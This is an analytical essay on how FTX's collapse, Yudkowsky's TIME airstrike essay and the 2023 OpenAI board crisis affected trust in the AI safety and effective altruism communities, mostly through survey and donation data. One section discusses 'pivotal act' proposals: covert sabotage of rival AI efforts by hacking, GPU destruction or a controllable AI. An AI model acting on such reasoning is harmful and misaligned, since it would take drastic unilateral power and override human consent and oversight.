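# How fragile is trust in the AI safety community? Evidence from FTX, the OpenAI board crisis and the airstrike proposal

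## Which three episodes are at issue, and what are they meant to predict?

The AI safety community is the loose network of researchers, organisations, funders and advocates who work to prevent catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). They worry most about a loss of control, in which AI systems far more capable than people pursue aims that nobody intended or can correct. Much of the community's technical research concerns "alignment", the problem of making such systems pursue human aims. Other members test new models, draft policy or campaign for a halt to development.

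Between November 2022 and November 2023, three events damaged the standing of people in or close to the AI safety community. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had committed large sums to AI safety, went bankrupt. One of the community's best-known writers proposed in TIME magazine that governments should enforce limits on AI by airstrike if necessary. The board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, but he returned within days and most of the directors left.

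### A small field and its larger relative

The AI safety community is small. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) put it at the equivalent of about 400 full-time workers in 2022, the year FTX failed, and about 1,100 in 2025. Roughly 600 of the 1,100 did technical research and 500 worked on policy, governance or advocacy. They worked in independent non-profits, university groups, government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, and safety teams inside the companies that build the most powerful systems. The numbers are rough because the analyst made an intuitive guess for each organisation after looking at its staff page and published work. One commenter noted that past estimates had only ever moved upwards and suggested that the true number of technical researchers might be 50% higher, or even double, which would still leave a field of one or two thousand people.

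Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good. It took shape among scholars at Oxford, and the movement's introduction, *Effective altruism in depth*, claims tens of thousands of adherents in more than 70 countries. Much of their work is unrelated to AI. They have helped to pay for 500 million malaria nets, campaigned against factory farming and lobbied for better defences against pandemics. The movement took up AI because it favours problems that are large, solvable and neglected, and for years the alignment problem seemed very neglected. It now lists helping to create the field of alignment research among its achievements.

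This is the movement's own account, but an academic study, *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, supports it. The paper traces the field's founding ideas to effective altruism, to the study of threats to human survival, and to longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. It also describes how web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions turned those ideas into careers. The paper's typical recruit is a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads about superintelligent machines, takes a job at a technology company and spends the evenings reading safety papers on a forum.

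The effective altruism (EA) and AI safety communities overlap heavily, though neither contains the other. In *Why I think building EA is important for making AI go well*, a director at 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with roots in EA, treated three communities as separate: effective altruists, people who work on AI safety in universities and companies, and rationalists, a mostly online movement devoted to better reasoning. A colleague commented on her memo that many of the people keenest to work on AI safety had come through EA. By September 2023, members were openly debating a separation. In *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety*, Barnes (2023) called it an open question whether EA should keep growing the safety field or become distinct from it.

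In 2023 Justen, Base and Li, who worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism, sent a survey to 54 AI safety experts and received 19 replies. A majority of respondents agreed that most EA-branded organisations wanting to contribute to AI safety should drop the EA brand. Most also thought that contact with EA generally made people's safety work better, so they seem to have objected to the name more than to the ideas. The sample is tiny and consists of experts whom the centre's staff already knew. If anything, such a group would probably view the brand more favourably than safety researchers at large.

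Outsiders seldom make these distinctions, because the two groups have shared donors, forums and staff, and officials and journalists keep meeting the same names under both labels. The confusion persisted in February 2026, when the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, attacked the AI company Anthropic in a dispute over military access to its models. In a statement reproduced in *Pete Hegseth declares Anthropic a supply-chain risk* (Peacock, 2026), he accused the company of hiding behind the "sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'". He evidently expected the movement's name to work as an insult, even though Anthropic is a business that sells AI systems.

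### The three episodes

**FTX, 11 November 2022.** FTX, which had been the world's second-largest cryptocurrency exchange, filed for bankruptcy, and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, resigned as chief executive (Morris, 2022, *FTX files Chapter 11 bankruptcy, Sam Bankman-Fried resigns as CEO*). The filing covered more than 130 entities and was by far the largest US bankruptcy of the year (Bloomberg, 2022, *FTX Empire Goes Bankrupt in Sudden Fall of Bankman-Fried*). Customers lost about $8 billion, investors $1.7 billion and lenders $1.3 billion. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy in 2023, and he received a 25-year sentence. In June 2026 an appeals court upheld both the conviction and the sentence (Neumeister, 2026, *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*), and that same week he applied for a presidential pardon (ABC News, 2026, *Sam Bankman-Fried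 loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case*). Bankman-Fried was connected to AI safety as a funder. He had committed large sums to effective altruist and longtermist causes through a grant-making body, the FTX Future Fund, which dissolved when the exchange collapsed.

**The TIME essay, 29 March 2023.** Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and had warned about AI for some twenty years, wrote in TIME that a proposed six-month pause in training the largest AI systems was not enough. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs and a legal limit on the computing power that anyone, including governments and armies, could use to train an AI system. If a country outside the agreement built a prohibited cluster of chips, he wrote, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Within two days he added that he meant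 lawful force by states under a treaty and did not favour the first use of nuclear weapons.

**OpenAI, 17 to 21 November 2023.** A non-profit board governed OpenAI. Its mission was to ensure that advanced AI benefits all of humanity, and its independent directors held no shares in the business. On Friday 17 November the board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. In its announcement, OpenAI (2023) said the reason was a lack of candour towards the directors and did not mention any dispute about safety. On Monday a letter circulated threatening that employees would leave unless the board resigned, and by evening more than 700 of a workforce of just over 750 had signed it. Late on Tuesday 21 November the company announced a deal for Altman's return. Axios' *Sam Altman to return as OpenAI CEO* (2023) reported that Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Ilya Sutskever would leave the board and that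 Adam D'Angelo would stay. Altman and Taylor later confirmed the arrangement to staff in *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*. Axios also set the affair against a wider argument about whether OpenAI and its competitors were releasing AI too quickly, though the directors had not cited safety as their reason.

### Why a small community depends on trust

Almost nobody in the AI safety community can order anyone else to do anything, though some of the bodies in the 2025 count are arms of government, and OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss a chief executive. Most members instead advise officials, try to persuade the public, take jobs at AI companies in the hope of changing them from within, and raise donations to pay for the rest. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* says their views stay in the debate because members are spread across industry,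 universities and policy organisations.

All of this depends on trust, meaning a willingness to rely on someone's honesty, competence and good intentions when one cannot check them. A legislator cannot check whether an AI system that does not yet exist will escape human control, so when an expert tells her that it might, she has to judge whether the expert is trustworthy.

The people who extend this trust are not all alike, and five audiences need separate treatment:

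- **Members** of the community supply its labour, often at the cost of a more conventional career. They can leave, or stay and stop using the name.
- **Donors** pay for the non-profit part of the field. A single large donor can matter a great deal, as the Future Fund showed in 2022.
- **Laboratory staff** are the engineers and researchers at AI companies, most of whom do not work on safety. They decide from day to day how seriously to take the colleagues who do.
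- **Policymakers** can turn advice into law, and have other advisers to choose from.
- **The general public** votes and answers opinion polls. Many people have never heard of effective altruism or of AI safety as a movement, and someone with no awareness of a group has no trust in it to lose.

These audiences can also differ in what they trust. Trust in people, trust in organisations and belief in the risk from AI are separate, and a fall in one is weak evidence of a fall in the others. A donor might conclude that Bankman-Fried was a crook but keep funding the charities he once supported, without changing her view of that risk. A legislator might instead come to suspect the whole subject because of him.

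### The case that has not happened

People worried about AI could lose trust in a more serious way by attempting a pivotal act, an idea their community has discussed for years. A pivotal act is a single drastic action, usually imagined as done with a powerful AI, that stops anyone else from building dangerous AI. The standard example, from Yudkowsky's June 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, is to "burn all GPUs", the chips on which companies train AI systems. In his illustration, a controllable AI would release microscopic machines to find and destroy every GPU. He added that he did not advocate doing this and was using it as a slightly exaggerated measure of how much power a pivotal act would take.

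The reasoning behind the idea starts from a race. Suppose one group is the first to learn how to build an AI capable of destroying the world, and is careful enough not to do so. Chips are everywhere and the methods keep improving and leaking out, so within two years, on Yudkowsky's estimate, five other groups will have the same capability, and some of them will be less careful. The first group gains nothing lasting by holding back, because the others can still go ahead. Building a weak and harmless system doesn't help either, because it cannot stop a reckless competitor six months later. On these premises, the careful group has a short period in which only it can act, and everybody dies if it wastes the chance.

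Someone who accepts every step will find ordinary objections much less persuasive. Breaking into a rival's computers is a crime, but they believe the alternative is extinction. Asking permission takes time and warns the rival. Yudkowsky also remarked that every known pivotal act was outside the range of ideas that respectable politics will consider, and he expected this to remain so. He was explaining his choice of example, but the remark implies that people who believe such an act is necessary have a motive to plan it in secret, because they would expect no legitimate authority ever to approve it.

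The number of people who think this way is uncertain. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who opposes such plans, wrote in *Pivotal act intentions* (2022) that he had heard the argument from dozens of people around effective altruism and the rationalist movement. Some were joking or half joking, but at least a dozen meant it. The methods he had in mind included hacking competitors and wiping their data, sending tiny robots to attack their hardware, and threatening to do such things. He did not believe that most effective altruists or rationalists held the view, and he said that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not seem to espouse it. This is one man's recollection of conversations, and he wrote partly to discourage such talk, but it does establish that serious people had proposed the idea before any of the three episodes.

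A unilateral plan is one group's plan to carry out a pivotal act without the consent of others. It is exposed if it becomes public before, during or after the attempt. An employee might resign and talk to a newspaper, or a competitor might trace an intrusion into its network. If the attempt succeeded, data centres around the world would stop working and people would want to know who had done it. No such plan has become public, so nobody can measure what exposure would do to trust in the AI safety community. The nearest evidence comes from three episodes in 2022 and 2023.

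None of the three episodes closely matches a secret, unilateral plan to stop AI by sabotage. FTX involved secrecy and a man who claimed to be doing good on a vast scale, but his crime was taking customers' money, which had no bearing on whether anyone could build AI. Yudkowsky did want to stop AI by force, but he said so in a magazine under his own name, and he wanted governments to do it by agreement. OpenAI's directors came closest to a small group acting suddenly on a matter of great consequence without consulting the people affected. However, they had the legal authority to act, and they dismissed an executive at their own company rather than sabotaging someone else's. A sabotage plan would combine FTX's secrecy, Yudkowsky's aim and the suddenness of the board's decision with an attack on other people's property, which none of the three involved. It is therefore unclear whether these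 episodes can predict how people would react if such a plan were exposed.

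## What can a scandal show about trust, and what can it not?

The three episodes can help predict the effect of an exposed plan only if we know what each of them did to trust. Researchers cannot run a controlled experiment on the collapse of an exchange, so the evidence has to come from natural experiments, which are events that researchers did not arrange but that change one condition sharply enough to compare before with after. FTX's bankruptcy, the TIME essay and Altman's dismissal all have exact dates, and most people did not expect them, which makes them easier to study than a reputation that declines over years.

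### From a date to an estimate

Comparing averages before and after an event is misleading if the thing measured was already rising or falling. Epidemiologists address this with a method called interrupted time series. *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions* (Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini, 2016) demonstrates it with Italy's ban on smoking in public places, which began on 10 January 2005. The paper fits a trend to monthly hospital admissions for acute coronary events before the ban, then extends it past that date to estimate what admissions would have been without the ban (the counterfactual). Actual admissions were about 11% below that estimate.

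The standard equation is short:

Y = β₀ + β₁T + β₂X + β₃TX

Y is the outcome, T is the time elapsed, and X is 0 before the event and 1 after it. β₀ is the starting level, β₁ is the trend before the event, β₂ is any sudden jump at the event, and β₃ is the change in trend after it. If a tenth of a charity's donors stopped giving in the first week and the rest carried on as before, the damage would appear in β₂. If the charity kept its donors but recruited new ones more slowly, the damage would appear in β₃.

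The equation doesn't identify a cause. The gap between the two lines reflects everything that changed around the same date. In Italy, for example, a new blood test for heart damage had been spreading through hospitals for several years. Lopez Bernal and colleagues therefore advise checking for other events at the time and for changes in how the data were recorded. Where possible, researchers should also follow a control series, which is exposed to the same background conditions but not to the event. They should decide whether they expect a jump, a bend or both before looking at the results, because a shape chosen afterwards may only fit chance fluctuations.

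### The newsletter that stopped growing

The EA Newsletter is the Centre for Effective Altruism's monthly email of articles, job openings and announcements. It gained an average of 289 subscribers a month between June 2020 and the start of November 2022, then lost an average of 153 a month between December 2022 and September 2023. In the equation, β₁ is about 289 and β₃ about −442. Had the earlier trend continued, the list would have grown by about 2,600 over those nine months. Instead it shrank by nearly 1,400, a difference of about 4,000 subscribers on a list of just under 60,000.

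Some of that gap may come from a data-cleaning error, which the centre later corrected, raising its figure for September 2023 from 58,136 to 58,742. If the comparison ended with the uncorrected figure, the true loss was closer to 86 a month and the swing closer to 375. The gap also depends on the starting date. The list roughly tripled during a Facebook advertising campaign in 2016 and 2017 and then barely grew in 2019, so a baseline starting in 2019 would project slower growth and a smaller gap.

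A harder problem is that the monthly figure combines new sign-ups and departures. Tremlett (2025), in *State of the EA Newsletter*, put the usual loss at 200 to 300 subscribers per issue. Most of their replacements had ticked a box when they signed up for the centre's online courses. Suppose that 250 people left every month both before and after FTX. A net gain of 289 would then require 539 new sign-ups a month, and a net loss of 153 would require 97, so the entire swing would come from a fall in sign-ups. The figure of 250 dates from 2025 and is only an illustration for 2022, but it shows that the list could shrink without any reader becoming disillusioned.

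Distrust of the movement may have kept newcomers away, but there were other reasons for fewer of them to arrive. In *Unexpected Event during Surveys Design*, Muñoz, Falcó-Gimeno and Hernández distinguish collateral events, which are reactions to the main event, from simultaneous events, which merely happen at the same time. A government announcing new measures in response to a terrorist attack is a collateral event.

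Besides any damage to trust, FTX's collapse deprived the effective altruism movement of expected funding. In May 2022 the philosopher William MacAskill, then the movement's leading public voice, wrote that Bankman-Fried had a fortune of $24 billion and intended to give away essentially all of it (quoted in Inside Philanthropy's *FTX Collapsed and Sam Bankman-Fried’s Wealth Vaporized. Where Does Effective Altruism Stand?*, 2022). Six months later the fortune was gone, and many effective altruist organisations paused or reduced their outreach. FTX caused that reduction, so in one sense it also caused the missing subscribers. But they are not evidence of distrust, because a movement that lost a major donor to a heart attack might also have cut its outreach.

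Publicity for MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, published in late summer 2022, complicates the baseline. Monthly views of the movement's homepage had stayed between 10,000 and 20,000 for five years but reached about 50,000 that October, so some decline was to be expected even if FTX had not collapsed. This matters a great deal for any comparison that starts in autumn 2022, but less for the newsletter's baseline of 289, because that is an average over 29 months and the book can have affected only the last few.

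ChatGPT appeared on 30 November 2022, nineteen days after the bankruptcy, and nobody can say with confidence whether it raised or lowered the numbers. It may have led people who would once have joined a general movement for doing good to join groups concerned only with AI instead. It may also have brought many worried newcomers to the effective altruists, who had been warning about AI for years. In that case the newsletter would have shrunk further without it, and the swing of 442 understates the damage.

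There is still a reasonable case for blaming FTX. The downturn began almost exactly when the exchange failed, while the other possible causes started earlier: Bitcoin had already lost about two thirds of its value over the preceding year, and US inflation had been high since 2021. Several unrelated measures also turned down at about the same time, and although a fall in cryptocurrency prices can explain fewer donations, it can hardly explain fewer hours spent on a discussion forum. FTX was therefore probably the main cause. The evidence that distrust drove the downturn is much weaker, because the loss of money and the cuts in outreach began at the same moment and could also explain it. It would help to compare the mailing list of a similar movement that had relied on a donor who went bankrupt but was honest, but no such list is at hand.

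### Three kinds of measure

Subscriptions show only how people behave. A loss of trust might also appear in what they tell pollsters or in what a group can achieve in politics.

Polls measure trust most directly, because pollsters can ask people whether they trust an organisation. But answers given before and after a scandal are hard to compare. *Analyzing the impact of events through surveys* (Bertoli, Jakli and Pascoe, 2026) distinguishes four sources of bias in before-and-after polls. Different people may respond the second time, other conditions may have changed, some respondents may have anticipated the event, and people may be less candid afterwards. Polling the same people twice removes the first problem, but respondents tend to repeat their earlier answers, which can hide a real change.

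Asking people to remember how they used to feel is no more reliable. At the end of 2023, the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked effective altruists how satisfied they had been with the community just after FTX collapsed. *Updates on community health survey results* (Moss, Elsey and Sleegers, 2024) compares some of those memories with the answers the same people gave at the time. They had rated their satisfaction at 7.4 out of 10 on average, but remembered it as 6.9. As a result, satisfaction since the collapse had fallen by 0.22 points when measured from the earlier survey, but risen by 0.27 when measured from memory. The researchers suggest that people were recalling a low point some weeks later, when they had learned more about the fraud.

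Behaviour is harder to fake, but it can lag behind opinion or have nothing to do with it. A donor may stop giving because her own investments collapsed. An engineer who no longer trusts his managers may stay for the salary. The EA Newsletter's subscriber count includes anyone who lost faith in the movement in 2022 but forgot to unsubscribe. Many subscribers never open the newsletter, according to the Centre for Effective Altruism, and only 14,535 people clicked on a link in it during 2025, when the list was approaching 64,000.

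Political influence matters most to a community that wants laws, but it is the worst guide to trust. If a government sets up an AI safety institute the year after a scandal, its ministers may have forgiven the advisers who proposed it, or they may have tried ChatGPT and become worried about AI. An adviser whose reputation is intact can lose access because an election replaced everyone she knew in government. Influence is also slow to appear and hard to attribute, since a bill may take years to pass and dozens of people can claim to have helped or blocked it.

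### The people who no longer answer

Surveys of members also suffer from survivor bias, because they miss the people whom a scandal drove out. If 100 members all rate a movement 8 out of 10 and a scandal lowers 20 of those ratings to 3, the average falls to 7. But if those 20 people leave before the next survey and the other 80 still answer 8, the average stays at 8 even though the movement has lost a fifth of its members.

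Effective altruism's surveys are vulnerable to this problem. The 2022 survey was already under way when FTX failed, so researchers could compare answers from before and after the crash. Moss and Sleegers (2023), in *FTX community response survey results*, warned that the most committed members tend to answer early, so later respondents might have been less satisfied even if nothing had happened. They compared members at the same level of engagement and found that satisfaction had fallen at each level. This comparison addresses the difference between early and late respondents, but not the absence of people who had left the community. They also acknowledged that anger might lead some people to answer a survey and others to skip it, so even the direction of the error is uncertain.

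The follow-up a year later shows a pattern that survivor bias would produce. Satisfaction had fallen by 0.22 points across all respondents, but by 0.41 among people whom the researchers could identify in both surveys. The first figure compares everyone who answered in 2022, including those about to leave, with a later group without them, and their absence keeps the later average higher. The estimates are too rough to settle whether this happened, since the plausible range for the matched group ran from almost no fall to 0.86 points. Moss, Elsey and Sleegers cautioned that their figures on how members had changed their behaviour "may be skewed in an optimistic direction", because people who had largely withdrawn were unlikely to respond. Matching respondents cannot correct for this, since a person who has left appears in only one of the two surveys, so researchers would have to find the people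 who left and ask them.

### Too few people to ask

National polls avoid survivor bias because they can still reach people who have left effective altruism, but hardly anyone in the sample knows what effective altruism is. In Rethink Priorities' Pulse survey of early 2025, 12% of about 5,600 US adults claimed to have heard of it, but 8% also claimed to have heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", which the pollsters had invented. Once respondents had to explain what effective altruism was, the estimate of awareness fell to between 1 and 2%.

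Every conclusion about how informed Americans regard the movement is based on between 1 and 2% of the 5,600 people surveyed, or 56 to 112 people. The standard error of a percentage is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. If the group numbered 80, a middle figure, and 67% were favourable, close to the survey's result, the standard error would be the square root of 0.67 × 0.33/80, or about 5.3 points. The usual 95% margin is 1.96 times that, roughly 10 points either way, so the true figure could be anywhere from 57% to 77%.

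Detecting a change is harder because both surveys have an error of this size. The standard error of the difference is 5.3 times the square root of 2, about 7.4 points, so two such surveys must differ by about 15 points for the difference to be statistically significant. Even a real fall of 15 points would be detected only half the time, and a real fall of 10 points would be missed about three times in four. These figures assume simple random samples. Weighting a sample to resemble the population usually widens the margins of error.

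A bigger survey is of limited help, because detecting a 5-point change would take about 680 people who know of the movement in each survey. At 1.5% awareness, that means questioning some 45,000 adults each time. Counting everyone who claims to know the term would give a sample of about 670 without enlarging the survey, but most of them would be guessing. If opinion among the 80 or so informed people fell by 30 points and the guessers' answers did not change, the average for the whole group would drop by less than 4 points, which is too little to detect.

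Low awareness also limited polls taken closer to the scandal. In October 2023 Rethink Priorities put awareness of effective altruism at 3%, or about 1% on a stricter test, and *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA* acknowledges that small changes are hard to assess from so low a base. Rethink Priorities ran its first Pulse survey, of 4,890 adults, in the summer of 2024, long after FTX failed, and the second followed less than a year later. Comparing the two therefore cannot measure the original shock, however many people took part.

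A poll that finds no measurable fall in the public's opinion of effective altruism is weak evidence that opinion did not fall among people who knew of it. The poll also cannot show how the other 98% or so of adults would have reacted if they had first heard of the movement through a crime.

### Three episodes, one year

A pattern across FTX, the TIME essay and the OpenAI affair is weaker evidence than it would be if the three were independent. They all fall within 376 days. FTX's founder publicly promoted effective altruism, press reports linked some of OpenAI's directors to it, and many of the same people judged both events. Rethink Priorities' follow-up survey opened in December 2023, less than three weeks after the announcement of Altman's return. Among members of the movement who gave reasons for their dissatisfaction, 13% named FTX as a very important one and 4% named OpenAI. Others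 mentioned sexual harassment or thought the movement paid too much attention to AI, and a single satisfaction score cannot show how much each of these reasons contributed.

These three episodes attract study because they visibly did harm, while blunders that people quickly forget do not. The average effect of the three is therefore likely to be larger than that of an ordinary blunder. Each episode also changed the audience for the next. OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in front of people who had spent a year reading about Bankman-Fried, and we can't observe how they would have reacted to the same decision in October 2022, before FTX collapsed.

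## How far and how fast did trust fall after FTX collapsed?

FTX collapsed before the TIME essay and the OpenAI crisis, so neither affected how people first reacted to it. The collapse is also the best documented of the three episodes, because effective altruists often survey themselves and publish the results. Most of the evidence is therefore about effective altruism rather than AI safety itself, but large sums of Bankman-Fried's money had linked the two.

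### What tied FTX to AI safety

Bankman-Fried presented his career as effective altruism in practice. He said he had gone into finance, and later cryptocurrency trading, because of "earning to give", the idea that some people do the most good by taking a highly paid job and donating much of what they earn. Kahn (2022), in Fortune's *Why Sam Bankman-Fried’s FTX debacle is roiling A.I. research*, explained that this mattered for AI because a fair number of researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind belonged to the movement or shared its view of AI, as did several of the billionaires who funded their work.

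The FTX Future Fund opened in late February 2022. In *Announcing the Future Fund*, its staff planned to distribute at least $100 million that year and thought they could manage up to $1 billion. The FTX Future Fund (2022) reported that by mid-June it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. About $20 million of this went to 76 AI projects and $34 million to 61 projects within effective altruism. The research group Ought received $5 million to build a research assistant from a language model, and Lionel Levine, his students and his collaborators at Cornell's mathematics department received $1.5 million to work on alignment theory. The fund also gave more than 100 people budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars each, to give away largely as they saw fit. Many people in the community therefore helped distribute Bankman-Fried's money and shared some of the credit for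 it.

By August the total for AI safety was probably about $32 million. For comparison, Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and probably the field's largest donor, spent about $46 million on AI safety in all of 2023.

More than nine tenths of the money FTX gave or promised to AI organisations went into Anthropic shares. FTX supplied $500 million of a $580 million funding round for the company, led by Bankman-Fried. Its total for over 70 AI organisations was more than $530 million, according to *How FTX’s Collapse Impacts AI*, which cites the New York Times. The shares passed to FTX's bankruptcy estate, which agreed in 2024 to sell two thirds of them for $884 million, well above what FTX had paid for the whole stake. The Block reported the sale from court documents in *FTX to sell two-thirds of Anthropic stake for $884 million*.

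Non-profits were more exposed than Anthropic because they had received gifts. Some were waiting for grants that would never arrive, and others had to worry about returning money they already had. The Center for AI Safety, a US research and advocacy group, had received $6.5 million from Bankman-Fried in 2022. During the fraud trial, Nover reported in *Hard Numbers* that FTX's new managers were looking into whether they could get it back.

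The Future Fund's team resigned on Thursday 10 November 2022, the day before FTX's bankruptcy (Reynolds, 2022, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit*). William MacAskill was among the five people who signed the resignation letter, which the team also posted on the effective altruism movement's main discussion forum (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned*). Almost from the start, members were asking about their own leaders as well as about FTX. In the comments on the post, a reader asked about an allegation that effective altruists had known of earlier misconduct by Bankman-Fried and covered it up, and the man who had made the allegation replied to clarify what he was and was not claiming.

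Four days after the bankruptcy, Kahn expected that if the movement fell into disrepute, AI safety would have much less money and disillusioned students would choose other careers. The loss of FTX's money was already certain, but whether students would turn away depended on how far trust fell.

### Members in December 2022

In December 2022 Rethink Priorities and the Centre for Effective Altruism added questions about FTX to the movement's regular survey and sent a separate link to people who had already finished it. *FTX community response survey results* covers 1,012 of the main survey's 3,567 respondents, who answered the new questions, and another 300 people who used the link, for a total of 1,312. The Centre had an interest in the results because respondents rated their trust in it, but it came out worst of the three organisations they were asked about, so there is little sign that its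 involvement softened the findings.

Respondents rated their satisfaction with the community on a ten-point scale, then recalled what it had been at the start of November. Average satisfaction had fallen by 0.54 points, and the median from 8 to 7. Memory may have distorted the earlier rating, but satisfaction also fell after the collapse in the daily answers to the main survey, which needed no recall.

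The average fall of about half a point came from a large minority of respondents whose satisfaction dropped, while a small majority reported no change. In a comment on *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?*, a June 2023 summary of the evidence, one analyst gave figures for the 951 respondents who had supplied both ratings. Satisfaction had fallen for 43% of them, stayed the same for 53% and risen for 4%. Among those whose ratings fell, two thirds had dropped by one point and about one in nine by three points or more, and the average loss was 1.5 points.

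In the same survey, 58% of respondents said FTX had given them concerns about the movement's central organisations, 55% about the community and its norms, and 48% about the leaders of those organisations. Only 25% had new concerns about the movement's principles or philosophy, while 66% said they had none. Respondents evidently distinguished the movement's ideas from the people in charge of promoting them.

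Respondents could have "concerns" about an organisation and still trust it, and large majorities tended to trust each of the three, Open Philanthropy most, then 80,000 Hours, then the Centre. On a more demanding question, 31% said they had substantially lost trust in the movement's public figures or leadership, leaving aside employees of FTX and its sister trading firm, Alameda Research. Some of that is spillover, meaning a loss of trust in people who had done nothing wrong but were associated with those who had. However, some respondents probably thought the leaders had themselves done something wrong by praising Bankman-Fried or failing to check him, and the survey cannot separate these judgements.

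FTX also made 38% of respondents less likely to associate publicly with effective altruism. Only 25% had new doubts about its principles, so at least 13% of the sample had become more reluctant to associate with it publicly without having new doubts about its principles.

### Were people who worried about AI less shaken?

Respondents who prioritized long-term risks, which included AI, pandemics and nuclear war, reported fewer concerns on all four questions. They were less inclined to distance themselves from the movement and more inclined to think it had responded well. They also trusted Open Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours more than other respondents did.

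This is a little surprising, because the Future Fund had supported these causes and their supporters had lost the most funding. Earlier surveys had found that people who favoured long-term causes were more satisfied with the community, so their answers in December 2022 may partly reflect a loyalty that existed before FTX failed.

The researchers found no significant difference between groups in how much satisfaction had fallen, but supporters of long-term causes were more likely than others to report that the crisis had harmed their mental health in the short term. They seem to have been about as disappointed as everyone else but to have drawn milder conclusions. The analysis groups AI with other dangers, so it is only indirect evidence of how people who cared mainly about AI reacted.

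The division between the most engaged respondents and the rest was stronger. The most engaged were more worried about the movement's central organisations and their leaders, but less worried about its principles. They were presumably the most likely to know those leaders or to have worked for them, and the most committed to the ideas.

### Members a year later

Rethink Priorities ran another, smaller survey between 11 December 2023 and 3 January 2024. Most of the 398 respondents had taken the previous survey and agreed to a follow-up, while others came through an announcement on the forum. Average satisfaction was 6.77, down from 6.99 shortly after the collapse, according to *Updates on community health survey results*. Trust in Open Philanthropy and the Centre for Effective Altruism had also declined. Estimated trust in 80,000 Hours fell as well, but by too little to rule out chance.

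The researchers asked which habits people had changed:

| Reported change | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Stopped referring to "EA" but still promoted its projects or ideas | 31% |
| Temporarily stopped promoting EA | 15% |
| Stopped using online EA spaces | 6.8% |
| Permanently stopped promoting EA projects or ideas | 6.3% |
| Stopped attending EA events | 5.5% |
| Stopped working on any EA projects | 4.3% |
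| Stopped donating to EA projects | 2.5% |

Even quite satisfied members dropped the name, whereas most of the changes lower in the table were common only among people whose satisfaction was below the midpoint of the scale. David Moss, one of the researchers, pointed out that fully committed people could drop the name because they thought it unwise to advertise the movement while the press was attacking it. To the extent that members reasoned this way, the 31% reflects their fear of what outsiders would think and is a poor guide to their own trust.

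Over the previous year, 39% had become at least slightly less engaged and 29% more engaged. The most engaged members seem to have lost the most satisfaction. Just after the collapse they were happier with the community than moderately engaged members, but a year later the difference had largely disappeared. They were also more likely than others to name leadership and scandals as reasons for dissatisfaction.

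FTX was only partly to blame for this. During 2023 members also learned of allegations that leaders had been warned about Bankman-Fried and of a case of sexual misconduct by a prominent figure. They also argued more about the earlier purchase of an abbey in Oxford as a conference venue. Many of the other complaints, such as elitism and a lack of diversity, were older than FTX, but Moss suggested that the scandal might have made people more receptive to them. On his account, much of the community had deferred to the central organisations because it assumed they knew what they were doing, and after FTX it stopped assuming this. This would explain why FTX itself was not the dominant complaint, though it would be hard to distinguish from several unrelated grievances accumulating at the same time.

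### Donors and pledges

EA Funds collects donations into pools of money that specialists distribute. Since its founding in 2017, it had drawn more donors every month than in the same month a year earlier. This growth ended in December 2022, the first full month after FTX's bankruptcy.

December is normally the platform's busiest time of the year, and over the previous five years it had averaged 36% more donors than November. In 2022 the increase was only 6%, which meant about 22% fewer December donors than the usual pattern would predict. The true shortfall may be larger, because the bankruptcy on 11 November probably also discouraged some donors later that month. The amount donated in December also rose less than usual, to 2.6 times the average of the previous three months, compared with 5.2 times in 2021 and 4.3 times in 2020.

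The amounts donated are harder to interpret than the number of donors, because donations through the platform peaked in 2021 and were already falling before FTX failed, and because a single large gift can change a month's total. In September 2023, for instance, one of the funds received $875,000, after raising about $1.3 million over the previous eight months. Without such gifts, the 2023 total would have been much lower.

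New pledges fell further than donations. Giving What We Can, another organisation in the movement, asks people to promise at least a tenth of their lifetime income to charity. In 2023 the rate of new pledges was about 70% lower than in 2022. It was lower still in January 2023, possibly because the organisation did not run a new year campaign. Publicity for MacAskill's book probably also raised the 2022 figure, so part of the decline would have happened anyway. Even so, the drop is the steepest in any of these measures. The pledge is also the largest commitment among them, and perhaps the one that people are quickest to postpone when they have doubts.

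Few existing supporters seem to have stopped giving. Only 2.5% of respondents to the follow-up survey had stopped donating to the movement's projects, although people who had left entirely were unlikely to answer it. Fewer people made new pledges, however. The declines in EA Funds donors and EA Newsletter subscribers could have come from fewer people joining, more people leaving or both.

Some measures hardly changed. At 80,000 Hours, website visits, podcast listening and applications for career advice dipped in the first half of 2023, but the organisation's figures as a whole showed no large effect. Its advertising and its outreach team, the biggest of any single organisation in the movement, may have hidden a decline in spontaneous interest. Attendance at the movement's London conference rose in 2023, and attendees were about as likely to recommend it as before. The equivalent event in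 the San Francisco area did worse than in 2022 on every measure, but the comparison is weak because the two years' events differed in season, venue and travel funding.

Large donors matter more to AI safety than either of these, but the only evidence about them is informal. Fundraisers quoted in *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?* said that a couple of significant donors had become more cautious about paying for movement-building, a few were giving more to fill the gap, and most had not changed. Their best guess was that fundraising for particular causes had hardly suffered. Fundraisers have an incentive to sound confident, but if they were right, donors reacted much as members did, holding FTX against the movement more than against the causes.

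### The argument over the results

That summary concluded that the crash had not affected overall sentiment towards effective altruism very much. Average satisfaction was still about 7.5 out of 10, most members trusted the main organisations, and outsiders had barely noticed. Several readers objected strongly. One called the response within the community "HUGE" and pointed out that nearly a third of members had substantially lost trust in their leaders.

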